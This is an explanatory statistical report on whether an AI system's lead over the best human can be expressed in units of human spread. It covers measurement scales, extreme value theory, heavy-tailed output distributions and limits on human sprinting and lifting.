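# Can superhuman capability be measured in units of human performance spread?

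## What a distance beyond the best human requires

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it outperforms every person who attempts it. Forecasters and evaluators often also want to say how far the system exceeds the best person. One way is to express this distance in units of human spread, meaning how much people differ on the same measure. A system might then be six standard deviations above the average professional, or as far above the best professional as the best is above an ordinary one. Some forecasters define superintelligence this way, as a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional.

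Suppose the runners in a town average 5 metres per second (m/s), and the standard deviation (SD) of their speeds, the usual measure of spread, is 1 m/s. A machine that runs at 15 m/s is then 10 SDs above average. This makes sense even though no person has ever run that fast, because metres and seconds are defined independently of runners. A difference of 1 m/s means the same thing between 10 and 15 m/s, where there are no people, as it does between 4 and 6 m/s, where most of them are.

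In August 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. The robot averaged 11.3 m/s and Bolt 10.4 m/s, so the robot's lead is a little under 0.9 m/s. Expressing that lead in units of human spread means dividing it by the spread of speeds in some group of runners, so the result depends on which group is chosen.

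The calculation needs three ingredients:

- a scale on which distances mean something
- a measure of spread that is finite and stable
- a stated population, which fixes who the best human is

### Scales on which distances mean something

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the standard classification of scales, which sorts them by how freely one can change their numbers without losing the information they record.

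An ordinal scale shows which of two things is higher but not by how much. Stevens's example is mineral hardness. The Mohs scale ranks a mineral above whatever it can scratch, with corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but diamond could be 50 without changing the order. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two stay equal in Fahrenheit because the conversion only multiplies by one constant and adds another. The zero is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" holds in any unit.

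A monotone transformation is a relabelling that keeps the order and may change every distance. Its effect is easiest to see on the gap multiple, the measure behind the definition of superintelligence above:

gap multiple = (AI − best human) / (best human − median human)

Suppose the median person scores 2, the best person 4 and the AI 6. The gap multiple is 2/2, or 1. Squaring the scores gives 4, 16 and 36, for a gap multiple of 20/12, or about 1.7. Raising two to the power of each score gives 4, 16 and 64, for a gap multiple of 4. The order is the same in all three cases. If the scale records only order, there is no reason to prefer one of these sets of scores to another, and a suitable choice of scores can produce any positive gap multiple.

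Multiplying every score by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change the gap multiple, because the added constant cancels in each subtraction and the multiplier cancels in the division. The same is true of a count of SDs, (AI − mean) / SD. Both units therefore need an interval scale but not a true zero. This is an instance of Stevens's general rule, restated in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), to use only statistics that come out the same under every legitimate relabelling. The rule allows medians and percentiles on an ordinal scale but not SDs.

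Stevens classed most of the scales psychologists use as ordinal, and described intelligence scales as ordinal ones that try to approximate interval scales. He wrote that, strictly, nobody should compute SDs on ordinal scales, but he saw no good purpose in a ban because the practice often led to fruitful results. The error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are. His defence is reasonable in the range where people score and researchers can check results against something else, but it is much weaker past the best human, where there are no people to check against.

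Some statisticians reject the classification. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its modern users, including designers of statistical software, ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. They criticise the typology as a guide to analysis, which doesn't change the arithmetic above. Someone who reports a gap multiple of 4, when another labelling gives 1, still needs to justify their choice of labelling.

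A quantity doesn't have to stay ordinal forever. The scratch test only ranks materials by hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that other methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, measure hardness on a ratio scale.

Even a ratio scale leaves a decision open, which in running is whether to measure time or speed. In April 2026 a robot won a Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, against a human record of 57:20, as Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports. *Prediction of half-marathon race time in recreational female and male runners* gives the human spread in both measures for 147 men. They took 106.8 minutes on average, with an SD of 17.3, and ran at 12.2 km/h, with an SD of 1.9.

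| | Measured in minutes | Measured in km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's lead over the average man | 3.3 SDs | 6.8 SDs |
| Robot's lead over the human record | 0.4 SDs | 1.6 SDs |

Both columns describe the same runners and the same robot. Minutes and kilometres per hour are both ratio scales, but speed is distance divided by time, so converting one to the other is nonlinear. A bigger sample does not remove the difference. The 7,018 finishes in *How accurate are runners' prospective predictions of their race times?* average 108 minutes 54 seconds with an SD of 18.2 minutes, which puts the robot 3.2 SDs ahead in time, almost exactly as before. Both columns are correct, but time saved and speed gained are different quantities, so any claim about distance beyond the best human has to specify which one it uses.

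### A spread that is finite and stable

The SD is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If two people run at 4 m/s and two at 6 m/s, the mean is 5 m/s and each runner is 1 m/s away from it, so the SD is 1 m/s.

A percentile is the share of a group that a given performance beats. Among 43,041 male finishers of the Boston Marathon in *Pacing strategy patterns and performance outcomes in marathon running*, 12.1% took less than three hours, so a man who ran exactly three hours was at about the 88th percentile. Percentiles depend only on the order of performances, so any monotone transformation leaves them unchanged. But they can't show how far a performance is beyond the best in the group. The fastest of those men took 2:09:17, so a machine that needed two hours and one that needed twenty minutes would both have beaten 100% of them.

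Several proposals for grading AI define a level above every human without specifying how far above. For example, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, the upper levels begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the last, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans.

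Percentiles stop at the best human. Standard deviations (SDs) can measure distances beyond that, but a single SD combines the spread on both sides of the average. The Boston men averaged 3:43:24, with an SD of almost 42 minutes. The winner was 2.3 SDs faster than average, and the slowest finisher, at 8:23:27, was 6.7 SDs slower. Slow runners therefore account for much of the SD, which would be the unit for measuring a machine's lead over the fastest runner.

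The SD is a less reliable unit for some things people produce than it is for marathon times. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve (the familiar bell shape), so a few people can account for much of the total. If 99 of 100 songwriters earn $1,000 a year and one star earns $1 million, the SD is about $99,000. Without the star, it is zero. The star is 9.9 SDs above the mean, and would still be 9.9 SDs above it on $10 million, because the higher income also increases the SD. Real incomes are less extreme, but their SD also depends on whether the sample includes a star. Under some heavy-tailed distributions, the SD has no finite value, and the SD calculated from a sample tends to keep growing as the sample does.

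### Which humans

The distance also depends on which group of people it is measured against. *Trends in Weather Conditions and Performance by Age Groups* reports that men in the Berlin Marathon averaged 3:56:38. That is about 13 minutes slower than the men in Boston, with nearly the same SD. A machine that ran a marathon in 90 minutes would be 3.2 SDs ahead of the average man in Boston and 3.6 ahead of the average man in Berlin.

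The choice of population can matter much more for gap multiples. If the population is widened from professional runners to all adults, the best human stays the same but the median drops a long way. The best human's lead over the median grows, so the same machine has a smaller gap multiple. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, criticises definitions based on outperforming people for leaving "human" unspecified, and argues that their apparent success depends on a favourable choice of reference group.

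In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same access to tools as the system. They would then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. They also considered a stricter requirement, that a system match the sample's top scorer on every ability, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This is a problem for any distance measured from the best human, because the top score in a sample belongs to one person and another sample would have a different top scorer.

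The description should also specify the tools people have and the date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call human performance a moving target because people with better technology and education can do more. They therefore set the bar for artificial superintelligence as a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A system could far outperform any individual and still fall short of that group.

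### Ability, test performance and output

So far this report has used "how good people are" to mean three different things. Ability is what a person can do across many occasions and many tasks of the same kind, and nobody observes it directly. Test performance is the score or time on a particular set of tasks. Output is what the work produces in the world, such as patients cured or programs that people use.

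The spread of human performance depends on the test. If a hundred accountants take an easy arithmetic test, nearly all will get full marks, so the spread will be close to zero however much they differ in ability. In running, the spread depends on the distance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts the fastest runners at about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile.

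A small difference in test scores can become a large difference in output. Suppose a job consists of 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A worker who gets single steps right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of such jobs, and one who gets them right 99% of the time finishes about 60%. The two are four percentage points apart on a test of single steps, but the better worker finishes almost eight times as many jobs. Which figure describes the difference between them depends on what one wants to know. Inferring differences in ability from differences in output is riskier than the reverse. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, but adds that it is unclear how much gaps like this reflect general cognitive ability and how much they reflect learning or other skills.

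The sprinting robot shows how a machine can lead on a test without a matching lead in useful work. Its lead of 0.9 m/s is real, but only in speed over 100 metres. The robot fell after hitting the padded barrier at the finish. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering quoted by ABC News, called the run a milestone and said the harder questions were whether robots can stop safely, recognise obstacles and recover from mistakes.

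### The candidate units

People who measure AI against humans use several units besides SDs and gap multiples. Rarity is the share of a population that would do at least as well. Elo ratings are fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores. A latent scale measures a quantity that a statistical model infers, such as ability estimated from right and wrong answers.

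| Unit | An example of its use | What it needs in order to be defined |
|---|---|---|
| Raw SDs | 6 SDs above the average professional | An interval scale; a finite, stable SD; a stated population |
| Gap multiple | Twice as far above the best as the best is above the median | An interval scale that continues past the best human; a stated population whose median and best are known and differ |
| Rarity | 1 person in 10,000 would do as well | An order; a stated population; people who match the system, or an assumed curve in their place |
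| Rating points | 400 points above the champion | Game results that connect the system to human players, directly or through other opponents; a formula from rating difference to expected score |
| Latent-scale units | 2 units above the best test-taker | Answers from people and systems to linked sets of questions, with some right and some wrong; an assumed curve from ability to the chance of a right answer |
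| Task time | Completes tasks that take an expert two days | Human working times for the tasks, from a stated group; a chosen success rate for the system |
| Output ratio | 20 times the best engineer's yearly output | A ratio scale for output; a fixed period and fixed resources; a stated population |

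## Theory: what statistics says about the best of many people

Any distance beyond the best human is measured from one person, the top performer in a group. That person's performance depends on the size of the group and the shape of the distribution, especially how fast it thins out at high values. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such maxima.

Suppose N people perform independently, and each result is a random draw from the same distribution. If one result is below a level x with probability F(x), the best of the N results is below x with probability F(x)^N, because all N must be below it. For most purposes, it is accurate enough to say that the best result usually lies near the level that one person in N exceeds. Schehr and Majumdar (2013) explain in *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* that typically only the maximum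 of N draws exceeds this level.

Real people are not quite independent, because they share teachers and copy each other's methods. Pruszczyk and Schehr show in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (2026) that the standard results still hold under weak correlations but not under strong ones, such as those between successive positions of a random walk.

### Normal curves

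If performance follows a normal curve, the best of a million people is near 4.75 SDs above the mean, and the best of ten million near 5.20. The average best is slightly higher, because an occasional outstanding individual pulls the average up. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 4.87 and 5.30. For ten billion people, more than are alive, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 6.45. Increasing the population 10,000-fold, from a million to ten billion, therefore raises the average best by only about 1.6 SDs.

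A common rule of thumb is that the best of N people is √(2 ln N) SDs above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million people this gives 5.26, which is half an SD too high. Pruszczyk and Schehr warn that the corrections for finite samples are particularly large for the normal curve.

By the same theory, the best person typically leads the runner-up by about 1/√(2 ln N) SDs. For a million people that gap is 0.19 SDs, and it shrinks as the population grows. Schehr and Majumdar show that, on average, second place leads third by half of the gap between first and second, and third leads fourth by a third of it.

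Francis Galton encountered these gaps in 1902 when he asked how to divide prize money between first and second place. He made each prize proportional to its winner's lead over third place. Pearson reports in *Life of Francis Galton* that among 100 normally distributed competitors, the best leads the runner-up by 0.360 SDs on average, and the runner-up leads third place by 0.202. The first prize should then be 0.562/0.202, or about 2.8 times the second. In very large fields this ratio approaches 3, because the first gap approaches twice the second.

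Pearson thought this explained why Shakespeare and Newton had no close rivals. The gaps do widen towards the top. Near the middle of a million people, neighbours are only a few millionths of an SD apart. But a lead of 0.19 SDs is still small. If someone is far ahead of every rival, a better explanation is that the quantity in question doesn't follow a normal curve.

It is often unclear what N should be. Galton observed that competitions attract few entrants partly because many people know they would lose, so he based his prizes on a much larger number of competitors than actually enter. Pearson added that the leading horses in the Derby are the best of all the horses that might have run, not only of those that did. The choice of N matters little under a normal curve, where a tenfold error moves the estimate for the best human by less than half an SD, but it matters much more under the skewed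 distributions discussed next.

### Lognormal and power-law output

A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a normal curve, so everything above applies to the logarithm. Let σ be the SD of the natural logarithm of output. If σ is 1, the best of a million people has a log output 4.75 above the median, and so produces about 116 times (e^4.75) as much as the median person. A gap of 0.19 in log output means the best person produces about 21% more than the runner-up.

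A power law, or Pareto distribution, has a heavier tail. If we count output in multiples of the smallest amount anyone produces, the share of people above x is x^(−α), and a lower α means a heavier tail. Setting this share equal to 1/N gives the typical output of the best person:

best of N ≈ N^(1/α)

With α = 1, ten times as many people means a best person who produces ten times as much.

The ratio of the best person's output to the runner-up's also follows a simple rule. If the runner-up produces y, the best person is a random draw from everyone above y. The share of those people who produce more than t times y is (ty)^(−α) / y^(−α) = t^(−α), which does not depend on the size of the population. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences that are easy to analyse, and *Logarithm of ratios of two order statistics and regularly varying tails* (Jordanova and Stehlík, 2019) uses them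 to estimate α from data.

The table gives lognormal output in multiples of the median and Pareto output in multiples of the minimum.

| Distribution | Best of a million | Best of ten million | Chance that the best of a million produces over 10 times as much as the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 116 | 181 | about 1 in a million |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 100 | 215 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 1 in 100 |
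| Pareto, α = 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10 |

The shape of the distribution affects how to judge an AI that produces ten times as much as the best human. If output is Pareto with α = 1, one population in ten contains a person who leads the next best by that much, so the AI's lead is within the range found among people. If output is lognormal, almost no population contains such a person. Knowing the best human's output isn't enough to tell how unusual the AI's lead is, because the lognormal distribution and the Pareto with α = 3 give similar values for the best of a million people but differ a thousandfold in the probability of a tenfold lead.

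Even heavier tails are possible in principle. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley) shows a power-law sample of 1,000 values in which the largest is 665% greater than the next. The sample's α is 0.5 (1.5 in the paper's notation, which describes the density curve). By the rule above, about 36% of such samples would have a lead at least as large. The next section takes up the empirical question of how heavy the tails of real human output are.

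Heavy tails also make the best human an unreliable reference point. Under a normal curve, the best of a million people falls between 4.69 and 5.00 SDs above the mean in half of all populations. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the corresponding range is about 8,000 to 23,000 times the minimum. An AI that produces 50,000 times the minimum has a gap multiple of 5.2 if the best human is at the bottom of this range and 1.2 if the best human is at the top. Whether the AI passes a threshold of 2 therefore depends on which exceptional people happened to be born.

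### Why SDs fail when α is 2 or less

The SD is the square root of the variance, which for a power law is finite only if the average of x² is finite. The density is αx^(−α−1), so the average of x² is the integral of x² times that density, or αx^(1−α), from 1 to infinity. The integral converges when α is above 2. When α is exactly 2, it grows with the logarithm of the upper limit, and when α is lower, it grows faster. The population therefore has no finite SD if α is 2 or less.

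Statistical software gives no warning when a distribution has infinite variance. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that the variance of a sample can always be computed, because the sample is finite. But the result doesn't approach a fixed value as the sample grows. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) explains that this is because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme value, which raises the variance.

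The growth rate follows from the formula for the best of N. For α below 2, the few largest values dominate the sum of squares, so the sum grows as the square of the best, N^(2/α). Dividing by N and taking the square root gives an SD that grows as N^(1/α − 1/2). The best performer's z-score, meaning their distance above the mean in SDs, then grows as

N^(1/α) / N^(1/α − 1/2) = √N

Apart from a constant factor, the z-score depends only on the number of people counted, not on α. At exactly α = 2, it grows slightly more slowly with that number. Whatever the distribution, nobody in a sample of N can be more than (N − 1)/√N SDs above the sample's mean. The star among 100 songwriters in the previous section, at 9.9 SDs, was at this limit.

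The next table shows the effect for α = 1.5, assuming that the best person in each row is at the typical level for a sample of that size and that everyone else follows the power law. In every row, the AI produces ten times as much as the best human.

| People counted | Best human's output | Sample SD | Best human's z-score | AI's lead over the best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 464 | 9 | 54 | 490 SDs |
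| 1 million | 10,000 | 20 | 510 | 4,600 SDs |
| 100 million | 215,000 | 43 | 5,000 | 45,000 SDs |

The AI's advantage is tenfold in every row, but its lead in SDs grows almost a hundredfold. The inflated SD also hides large differences among people. In the bottom row, someone who produces 40 times the minimum is in the top 0.4% of the population but less than one SD above the mean. *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* (2018) makes the same point formally by showing that many distributions with infinite variance produce no outliers, as measured in SDs, once the sample is large enough. It concludes that the SD cannot measure distance for these distributions.

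The SD is finite when α is above 2, but a sample may still estimate it poorly. The square of a Pareto quantity is also Pareto, with exponent α/2, so the sample variance has infinite variance unless α exceeds 4. When α is between 2 and 4, one exceptional person in the sample can noticeably change the estimated SD, which is the unit of measurement.

*Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) defends the variance as a faithful measure of dispersion for power laws, even when it is infinite, because it is so sensitive to extremes. The sample variance fluctuates greatly, but dividing it by something that fluctuates to the same degree gives a stable ratio. Such ratios are well suited to measuring inequality within a group. However, measuring the distance to an AI outside the group requires a unit that stays the same when more people join, and the ratio doesn't supply one.

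Two other units do stay the same. One is the distance from the median to the 90th percentile, which is usable under any heavy tail because, as *Growth, development, and structural change at the firm-level* (2020) notes, the quantiles of a sample converge even when its variance does not. The other is the SD of the logarithm, which for a Pareto distribution is exactly 1/α. With α = 1.5, an AI that produces ten times as much as the best human is 3.5 log SDs ahead (ln 10 × 1.5), whether one counts 10,000 people or 100 million. But switching to logarithms changes what the unit measures, as the following example shows.

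### One AI, two verdicts

Suppose human output is lognormal with σ = 1, there are a million people, and an AI produces ten times as much as the best of them. The variance is finite here, so the SD is well defined. If the median person's output is 1, the mean is e^0.5, or 1.65, and the SD is √(e² − e), or 2.16.

| | Raw output | Natural logarithm of output |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | 1 | 0 |
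| SD | 2.16 | 1 |
| Best human | 116 | 4.75 |
| AI | 1,160 | 7.06 |
| AI's lead over the best human | 1,044 | 2.30 |
| Lead in SDs | about 480 | 2.3 |
| Gap multiple | 1,044/115 = 9.1 | 2.30/4.75 = 0.48 |

If superintelligence is defined as a gap multiple of at least 2, this AI easily qualifies on the raw scale. It falls well short on the log scale, where its lead over the best human is less than half the distance from the median person to the best. To reach a gap multiple of 2, it needs to produce about 3 times as much as the best human on the raw scale, but about 13,500 times as much on the log scale, because there it has to repeat the best human's 116-fold advantage over the median person twice.

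Increasing the number of people to ten million, with the AI still at ten times the best human's output, raises the raw lead from about 480 SDs to about 750 but leaves the log lead at 2.3 SDs. The raw gap multiple stays close to 9 because the best human is so far above the median that the distance between them is nearly equal to the best human's whole output. Whenever that is true, an AI that produces k times as much as the best human has a raw gap multiple close to k − 1, whatever the spread of human output. In this example, the gap multiple therefore adds almost no information beyond the fact that the AI produces ten times as much as the best human.

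The log gap multiple does use the spread. It is ln k divided by the product of σ and the best human's normal score (4.75 for a million people), so the same tenfold advantage gives a larger multiple in a field where people differ less. If σ were 0.25, the best human would produce only 3.3 times as much as the median, and the AI's log gap multiple would be 1.9, close to the threshold.

The right scale depends on the purpose. An employer who gains equally from each extra unit of output should use the raw scale. The log scale treats each doubling as an equal step, which suits a process in which advantages multiply, such as when a better researcher picks better problems and solves a larger share of them faster. Suiting one of these purposes doesn't make a scale a natural measure of ability.

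### Turning percentiles into SDs

Using ranks is one way to avoid choosing a scale. A normal score converts the percentage of people a performance beats into the point on a standard normal curve with that percentage below it. A performance that beats 84% of people gets a score of 1, one that beats 97.7% gets 2, and one that only one person in 10,000 exceeds gets 3.7. In small groups, each rank is by convention given its average position on the curve. A University of Washington table gives 1.54 for the best of ten people and 1.00 for the runner-up.

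Galton proposed an early version of this conversion in *On a Proposed Statistical Scale*, as a way to find the average height of a crowd without measuring everyone. His method was to line people up by height and measure only the person in the middle and the person a quarter of the way along. The first measurement gives the average, and the difference between the two gives the spread. The ranking and these two measurements are enough to reconstruct the whole curve because height is close to normally distributed. The modern conversion skips the measurements and assigns a normal curve to anything people can be ranked on.

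Normal scores, like the percentiles they come from, stay the same under any monotone transformation. They can also be computed for any heavy-tailed distribution, even one with infinite variance. In the lognormal example, the best human has a normal score of 4.75 in either column of the table.

The same idea helps when a scale has no fixed meaning over time. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (Leonelli, 2026) compares the dominance of tennis players across almost six decades. It sets the threshold for dominance so that a chosen number of players exceed it per week on average, rather than using a fixed number of rating points. The comparison then depends on how rare it was to be so far ahead of one's contemporaries.

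However, normal scores discard the size of differences in performance. The best of a million people gets 4.75 whether they beat the runner-up by 1% or tenfold. A songwriter who scores 4.75 on income and a sprinter who scores 4.75 on speed are equally rare, but the songwriter may earn thousands of times the median income, while the sprinter runs at perhaps twice the median speed.

If an AI beats everyone, the percentage of people it beats can't be converted to standard deviations, because a normal curve reaches 100% only at infinity. Some forecasters still score such systems by assuming a curve that extends the human distribution beyond the best person.

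The AI's score then depends on which curve is used to extend the human data. In the worked example, extending the lognormal curve gives the AI a normal score of 7.06, a level that about one person in 1.2 trillion would reach. A Pareto tail with α set to 2.9 gives the same output, 116, for the best of a million people. Under that tail, an output ten times higher is 800 times rarer, so about one person in 800 million would reach it, and the AI's normal score is 5.96. The two curves fit the best human equally well but differ by more than 1 SD on the AI, and no data on a million people could show which is right that far out.

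### When human performance has a ceiling

Some distributions end at a level nobody can exceed. Extreme value theory covers all these cases with one number, the tail index ξ (xi). If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite when ξ is 1/2 or more. If ξ is zero, the tail thins out faster than any power law, as normal and lognormal tails do. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite ceiling. Researchers can estimate ξ from the top few per cent of results and, if it is negative, calculate the ceiling.

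Einmahl and He (2025) did this for sprinting in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*. They used up to five annual best times from each of 5,618 men and 2,528 women between 1991 and 2023, converted the times into speeds, and estimated a tail index of about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women.

| 100 metres | World record | Estimated limit | Cautious limit (95% confidence bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
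| Men | 9.58 s | 9.56 s | 9.49 s |
| Women | 10.49 s | 10.34 s | 10.20 s |

On these estimates, men could beat Usain Bolt's average speed by at most about 0.02 m/s, or 0.1 m/s on the cautious figure. The sprinting robot in Beijing beat Bolt's speed by 0.85 m/s. The robot is therefore well beyond the estimated human limit as well as the record, which is a stronger statement than any count of SDs. If the estimates are right, no human could match it under current conditions, however large the population. Extending a normal curve to the robot's speed would still give a tiny fraction of humanity, but that number would be an artefact of the curve.

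A ceiling also makes the best human a steadier reference point. With a tail index of −0.20, ten times as many sprinters would reduce the distance between the best of them and the limit by 37%. When that distance is already a few hundredths of a second, the record can hardly improve. In the Pareto case, by contrast, the best of ten times as many people can be ten times better.

Finding the limit of human performance is harder when records do not show the most each person can do. In Olympic weightlifting, athletes choose the weight for each attempt. A lifter who succeeds at 180 kg and 185 kg and then fails at 190 kg is recorded at 185 kg, but might have managed 188 kg. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) models each athlete's true maximum as a hidden quantity. It treats each attempt as a test of that maximum, and each declared weight as evidence of what the athlete expects to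 lift. The study covers 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes.

For men, it finds a probability above 99.9% that a ceiling exists. At a bodyweight of 110 kg, this ceiling is 1–3% above the heaviest lifts since 2019. The evidence for women is weaker, with probabilities of 96% for the snatch and 94% for the clean and jerk, and at 86 kg their ceilings are 12% and 16% above the heaviest lifts. Using only each athlete's best lift would have raised the men's ceilings by 6 kg and 12 kg. The competition data don't show how far below their limit athletes choose to lift, so Leonelli relies on outside evidence about how much a person's maximum strength varies between attempts.

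These ceilings apply to particular conditions, such as drug use and equipment rules. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) attributes sudden jumps in some athletic records, especially in throwing and long-distance running, to the introduction or prohibition of drugs. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) estimates the fastest possible time for each swimming event and adjusts current records for the rules on full-body suits. Retests of weightlifters' samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics exposed 61 doping violations, 34 of them by medallists, so Leonelli starts the main analysis in 2017.

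A ceiling on strength or speed doesn't imply one on intellectual work. Muscles and bones limit how much a person can lift, but nothing comparable obviously limits how many people use a program or how much a discovery is worth. When intellectual performance does show a ceiling, the test may be the cause. If the median person gets 70% on an exam and the best person gets 98%, no AI can beat the best person by more than 2 points, so its gap multiple can't exceed 2/28, or about 0.07, however capable it is.

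## Records of output: how unequal human performance is

Whether an SD can serve as a unit for human output depends on how heavy the tails of the output distribution are. For most of the twentieth century, personnel psychologists assumed that job performance follows a normal curve, and their methods often produced one. Some had supervisors grade staff on a forced bell curve. Others advised dropping or adjusting the figures of any salesperson who sold far more than everyone else.

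### Papers, prizes, elections and goals

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) used 198 samples covering 633,263 people to test the assumption that performance follows a bell curve. They counted results instead of using supervisors' ratings, because raters who have learned to expect a bell curve will produce one.

| Group | People | What they counted | Samples closer to a Pareto than a normal curve |
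|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 490,185 | Articles in a field's five leading journals, 2000 to mid-2009 | 54 of 54 |
| Entertainers | 17,750 | Award nominations, bestseller listings, critics' rankings | 42 of 42 |
| Politicians | 42,745 | Times elected, or time in office | 31 of 42 |
| Athletes, successes | 25,283 | Goals, home runs, wins, medals | 42 of 43 |
| Athletes, failures | 57,300 | Fielding errors, fumbles, yellow cards | 17 of 17 |

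They fitted both curves to each sample and compared them with the chi-square statistic. At each level of output, this squares the difference between the predicted and actual number of people, then divides by the predicted number. The results are added up, and a lower total means a better fit. The Pareto curve fit better in 186 of the 198 samples. Eleven of the 12 exceptions were legislatures, where a politician who wins by 1% gets the same score as one who wins by 25%.

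The normal curve fits worst among top performers. It predicts that about 35 of 25,006 agricultural researchers would have published ten or more articles, but 460 did. It predicts that 13 members of the US House of Representatives would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 did.

O'Boyle and Aguinis also report the output of researchers at the percentiles one, two and three SDs above the mean of a normal curve. These figures show how much output each additional SD represents.

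| Percentile of researchers | Normal score | Articles above the median | Articles above the median if every SD were worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84th | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 97.7th | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 99.86th | 3 | 25 | 6 |

The first step up from the median adds two articles, the second five and the third eighteen. Employers who estimate the value of better hiring usually assume equal steps. At a standard estimate of $11,327 per SD, three equal steps make a worker at the 99.86th percentile worth $33,981 more than the median worker. If value instead rises in proportion to the researchers' article counts, the difference is about $141,600.

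On a log scale, the steps are almost equal. The median researcher published one article, so the other three published 3, 8 and 26. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.1, 2.1 and 3.3, close to what a lognormal distribution with σ = 1 would give. The shares of total output also fit this distribution. The top 1% of researchers wrote 10% of the articles and the top 5% wrote 26%, compared with 9% and 26% under the lognormal. A Pareto curve that matches the share of the top 5% gives the top 1% nearly 13%. A lognormal curve therefore fits these figures slightly better, although O'Boyle and Aguinis describe their data as Paretian.

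### Why beating the normal curve proves little

Everyone in the research samples has at least one article, and in nearly every field the median is also one. In those fields no values fall below the median, so a symmetric curve cannot fit the data, and almost any skewed curve would fit better.

The size of the difference in fit is also misleading. The average chi-square total for researchers was 44 trillion for the normal curve and 23,888 for the Pareto. Totals reach the trillions because the statistic divides by the predicted number of people, so one person at a level where the curve predicts a trillionth of a person adds about a trillion. The Pareto curve also fits poorly. If it had generated the data, its total would typically be close to the number of output levels compared, which can't be in the thousands because the most prolific researcher in any field wrote 120 articles.

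Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-law Distributions in Empirical Data*, set out better tests, which check whether a power law is a reasonable fit at all, not only whether it fits better than an alternative. They applied these tests to 24 datasets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, and ruled the power law out for some.

### Does the skew come from the measure?

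Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme skew may come from the choice of measure. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can show how job performance is distributed. For example, it must reflect what workers do and combine several kinds of behaviour.

Another of their objections concerns who is in the sample. They illustrated it by sampling only the upper tail of a normal distribution. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, regards this as their key demonstration. The top 1% of a normal curve begins 2.33 SDs above the mean, and half of the people in it are below 2.58. The best of a thousand such people is near 4.26. The lower half of this group therefore spans a quarter of an SD, and the upper half about 1.7. Anyone who studied only these people would see a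 strongly skewed distribution, although the population is normal.

Many of the samples in the 2012 study are elites of this kind. Every researcher had published in a leading journal, and some of the sports data cover only the top players. But selection can't explain all of the skew. As selection gets stricter, the top of a normal curve looks more like an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks by the same proportion with each equal step. The study includes 16,574 geneticists. In an exponential distribution, the best of that many people would be about 9 SDs above the mean, but the most prolific geneticist is 54 SDs above it. The counts come from Google Scholar, so this record could combine several people who share a name, but the top researcher is also more than 9 SDs above the mean in most of the other fields.

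The spread in performance depends on what is counted as much as on who is counted. Later data on 219 call-centre employees record both calls and revenue per hour over the same three months. The busiest employee made 7 times as many calls per hour as the least busy, and the top earner brought in 86 times as much revenue per hour as the lowest. The SD was 29% of the mean for calls and 90% for revenue. Both measures record how well these people did their jobs, but an SD of calls and an SD of revenue are very different units.

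Sports totals also depend on playing time. A blog post, *if you redefine performance magical things happen* (2015), objects that O'Boyle and Aguinis equate performance with output. All professional basketball players are extremely good, but a slightly better player may get much more time on court and so score many more points. The study's own data on failures support this objection. Career errors and penalties had heavy tails, as goals and points did, and O'Boyle and Aguinis noticed that the stars of one dataset were often the worst offenders in the other. We would expect this if both totals largely measure time on the field.

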